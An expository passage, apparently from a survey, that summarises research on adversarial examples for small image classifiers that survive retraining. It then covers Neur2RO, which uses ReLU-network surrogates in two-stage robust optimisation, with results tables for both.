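An optimal adversarial example is computed for one set of weights, so it may stop working when the owner retrains the network. In *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, Rambau and Richter (2025) look for the nearest input that fools several networks at once. They extend Fischetti and Jo's minimum-distortion model, keeping its l1 distance and its requirement that the target class lead by 20%. The networks share the input, but each has its own copy of the constraints and on/off variables.

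Both of their methods use the original network and five others. The inner method makes the other five by changing the original weights and biases slightly, by a total of 0.05. The outer method trains new networks from scratch on the same data and keeps those whose predictions are similar to the original's. The weights of these networks can be very different from the original's. In one set of five, the total difference was between 893 and 971, yet all five had about the same accuracy.

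Rambau and Richter tested the methods on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, using networks with three hidden layers of eight neurons. They chose one image and one target class for each of the ten types of clothing and tried each adversarial example on 15 fresh networks of each kind.

| Method | Target class predicted after small weight changes | Target class predicted after training from scratch | Average l1 distance | Solving time |
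|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network only | 100% | 6% | 11.1 | 3–16 seconds |
| Inner | 100% | 6% | 11.1 | 3–26 minutes |
| Outer | 100% | 42% | 17.2 | 5 minutes–8.6 hours |

The inner method did not improve on the ordinary examples, which already survived every weight change, probably because the 20% lead was large enough. These changes were very small, comparable to retraining on a single extra image.

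The outer method did much better on networks trained from scratch, although its success rate varied from 7% for one image to 67% for two others. Its examples were about 55% farther from the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the larger change. The experiment doesn't include ordinary examples at the same distance to separate the two effects.

Success here means the network predicts the chosen target class. In another 38% of trials, the ordinary examples made the network predict a different wrong class, but Rambau and Richter don't attribute these errors to the method. The networks get about 15% of unaltered test images wrong, so some of the errors might have happened anyway.

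Rambau and Richter also tried to attack a network without using its weights, by training substitutes on the same data. The outer method reached the target class for two of ten images, the ordinary method for one and the inner method for none. They acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rank the methods. The solving times also suggest that much larger networks would take too long to solve.

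### Finding the worst scenario for a decision

The same search is also useful in planning problems. Suppose a company has to decide which warehouses to open before it knows how much its customers will order. Once the orders arrive, it assigns each customer to a warehouse as cheaply as possible. The company wants the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. Finding the worst case for even one plan is hard, because computing the cost of each possible set of orders requires solving an optimisation problem.

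*Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization* (Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues, 2024) trains a ReLU network to predict the cost of the best response to a given plan and scenario. Its method, Neur2RO, chooses the best plan for the scenarios found so far, then searches for a scenario that maximizes that plan's predicted cost. If the new scenario is worse than those already found, Neur2RO adds it to the list and repeats both steps.

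The search for a scenario has the same form as the optimal adversary problem. The scenario is the input, the set of possible scenarios replaces the radius, and the predicted cost replaces the margin. Dumouchelle and colleagues compared an exact search, which used Gurobi and the big-M formulation, with Ipopt, a local solver that follows gradients. The error in the table is the gap between a plan's worst-case cost or profit and the best result from any method they tested.

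| Problem | Exact, median error | Ipopt, median error | Exact, average time | Ipopt, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 80 items, hardest type | 0.436% | 0.028% | 12 s | 10 s |
| Choosing investments, 10 items | 1.014% | 1.383% | 60 s | 2 s |
| Choosing investments, 50 items | 0.008% | 0.013% | 808 s | 444 s |
| Warehouses, 20 sites and 50 customers | 0% | 0% | 37 s | 72 s |

Both versions were far faster than an established exact method for the original knapsack problem, which reached its three-hour limit on the instances in the first row. Ipopt gave the lower median error in 23 of the 28 groups of knapsack problems and was faster in 24.

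A weaker search can lead to better plans, possibly because the exact search maximises the predicted cost rather than the real one. It may pick a scenario whose predicted cost is much too high, which is in effect an adversarial example against the predictor, and the next plan then guards against a danger that doesn't exist.

Ipopt did worse on the warehouse problem, where some plans can't serve every customer in every scenario. A second output of the network predicts how badly a plan falls short, and the search has to find the scenarios where this happens. The exact version produced workable plans in 89% of cases, compared with about 80% for Ipopt. Testing each of the exact version's plans on 100 random scenarios and rejecting those that failed raised its share of workable plans to 98%.

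Dumouchelle and colleagues prove that if the predicted cost is never wrong by more than α, the final plan's worst-case cost is within 2α + ε of the best possible, where ε here is the method's stopping tolerance. The proof needs the exact search, because Ipopt might stop without finding the worst predicted scenario. It also assumes that every plan has a workable response to every scenario, which isn't true of the warehouse problem. And α has to bound the prediction error for every plan and scenario, including those not in the training data, so a low average error isn't enough.
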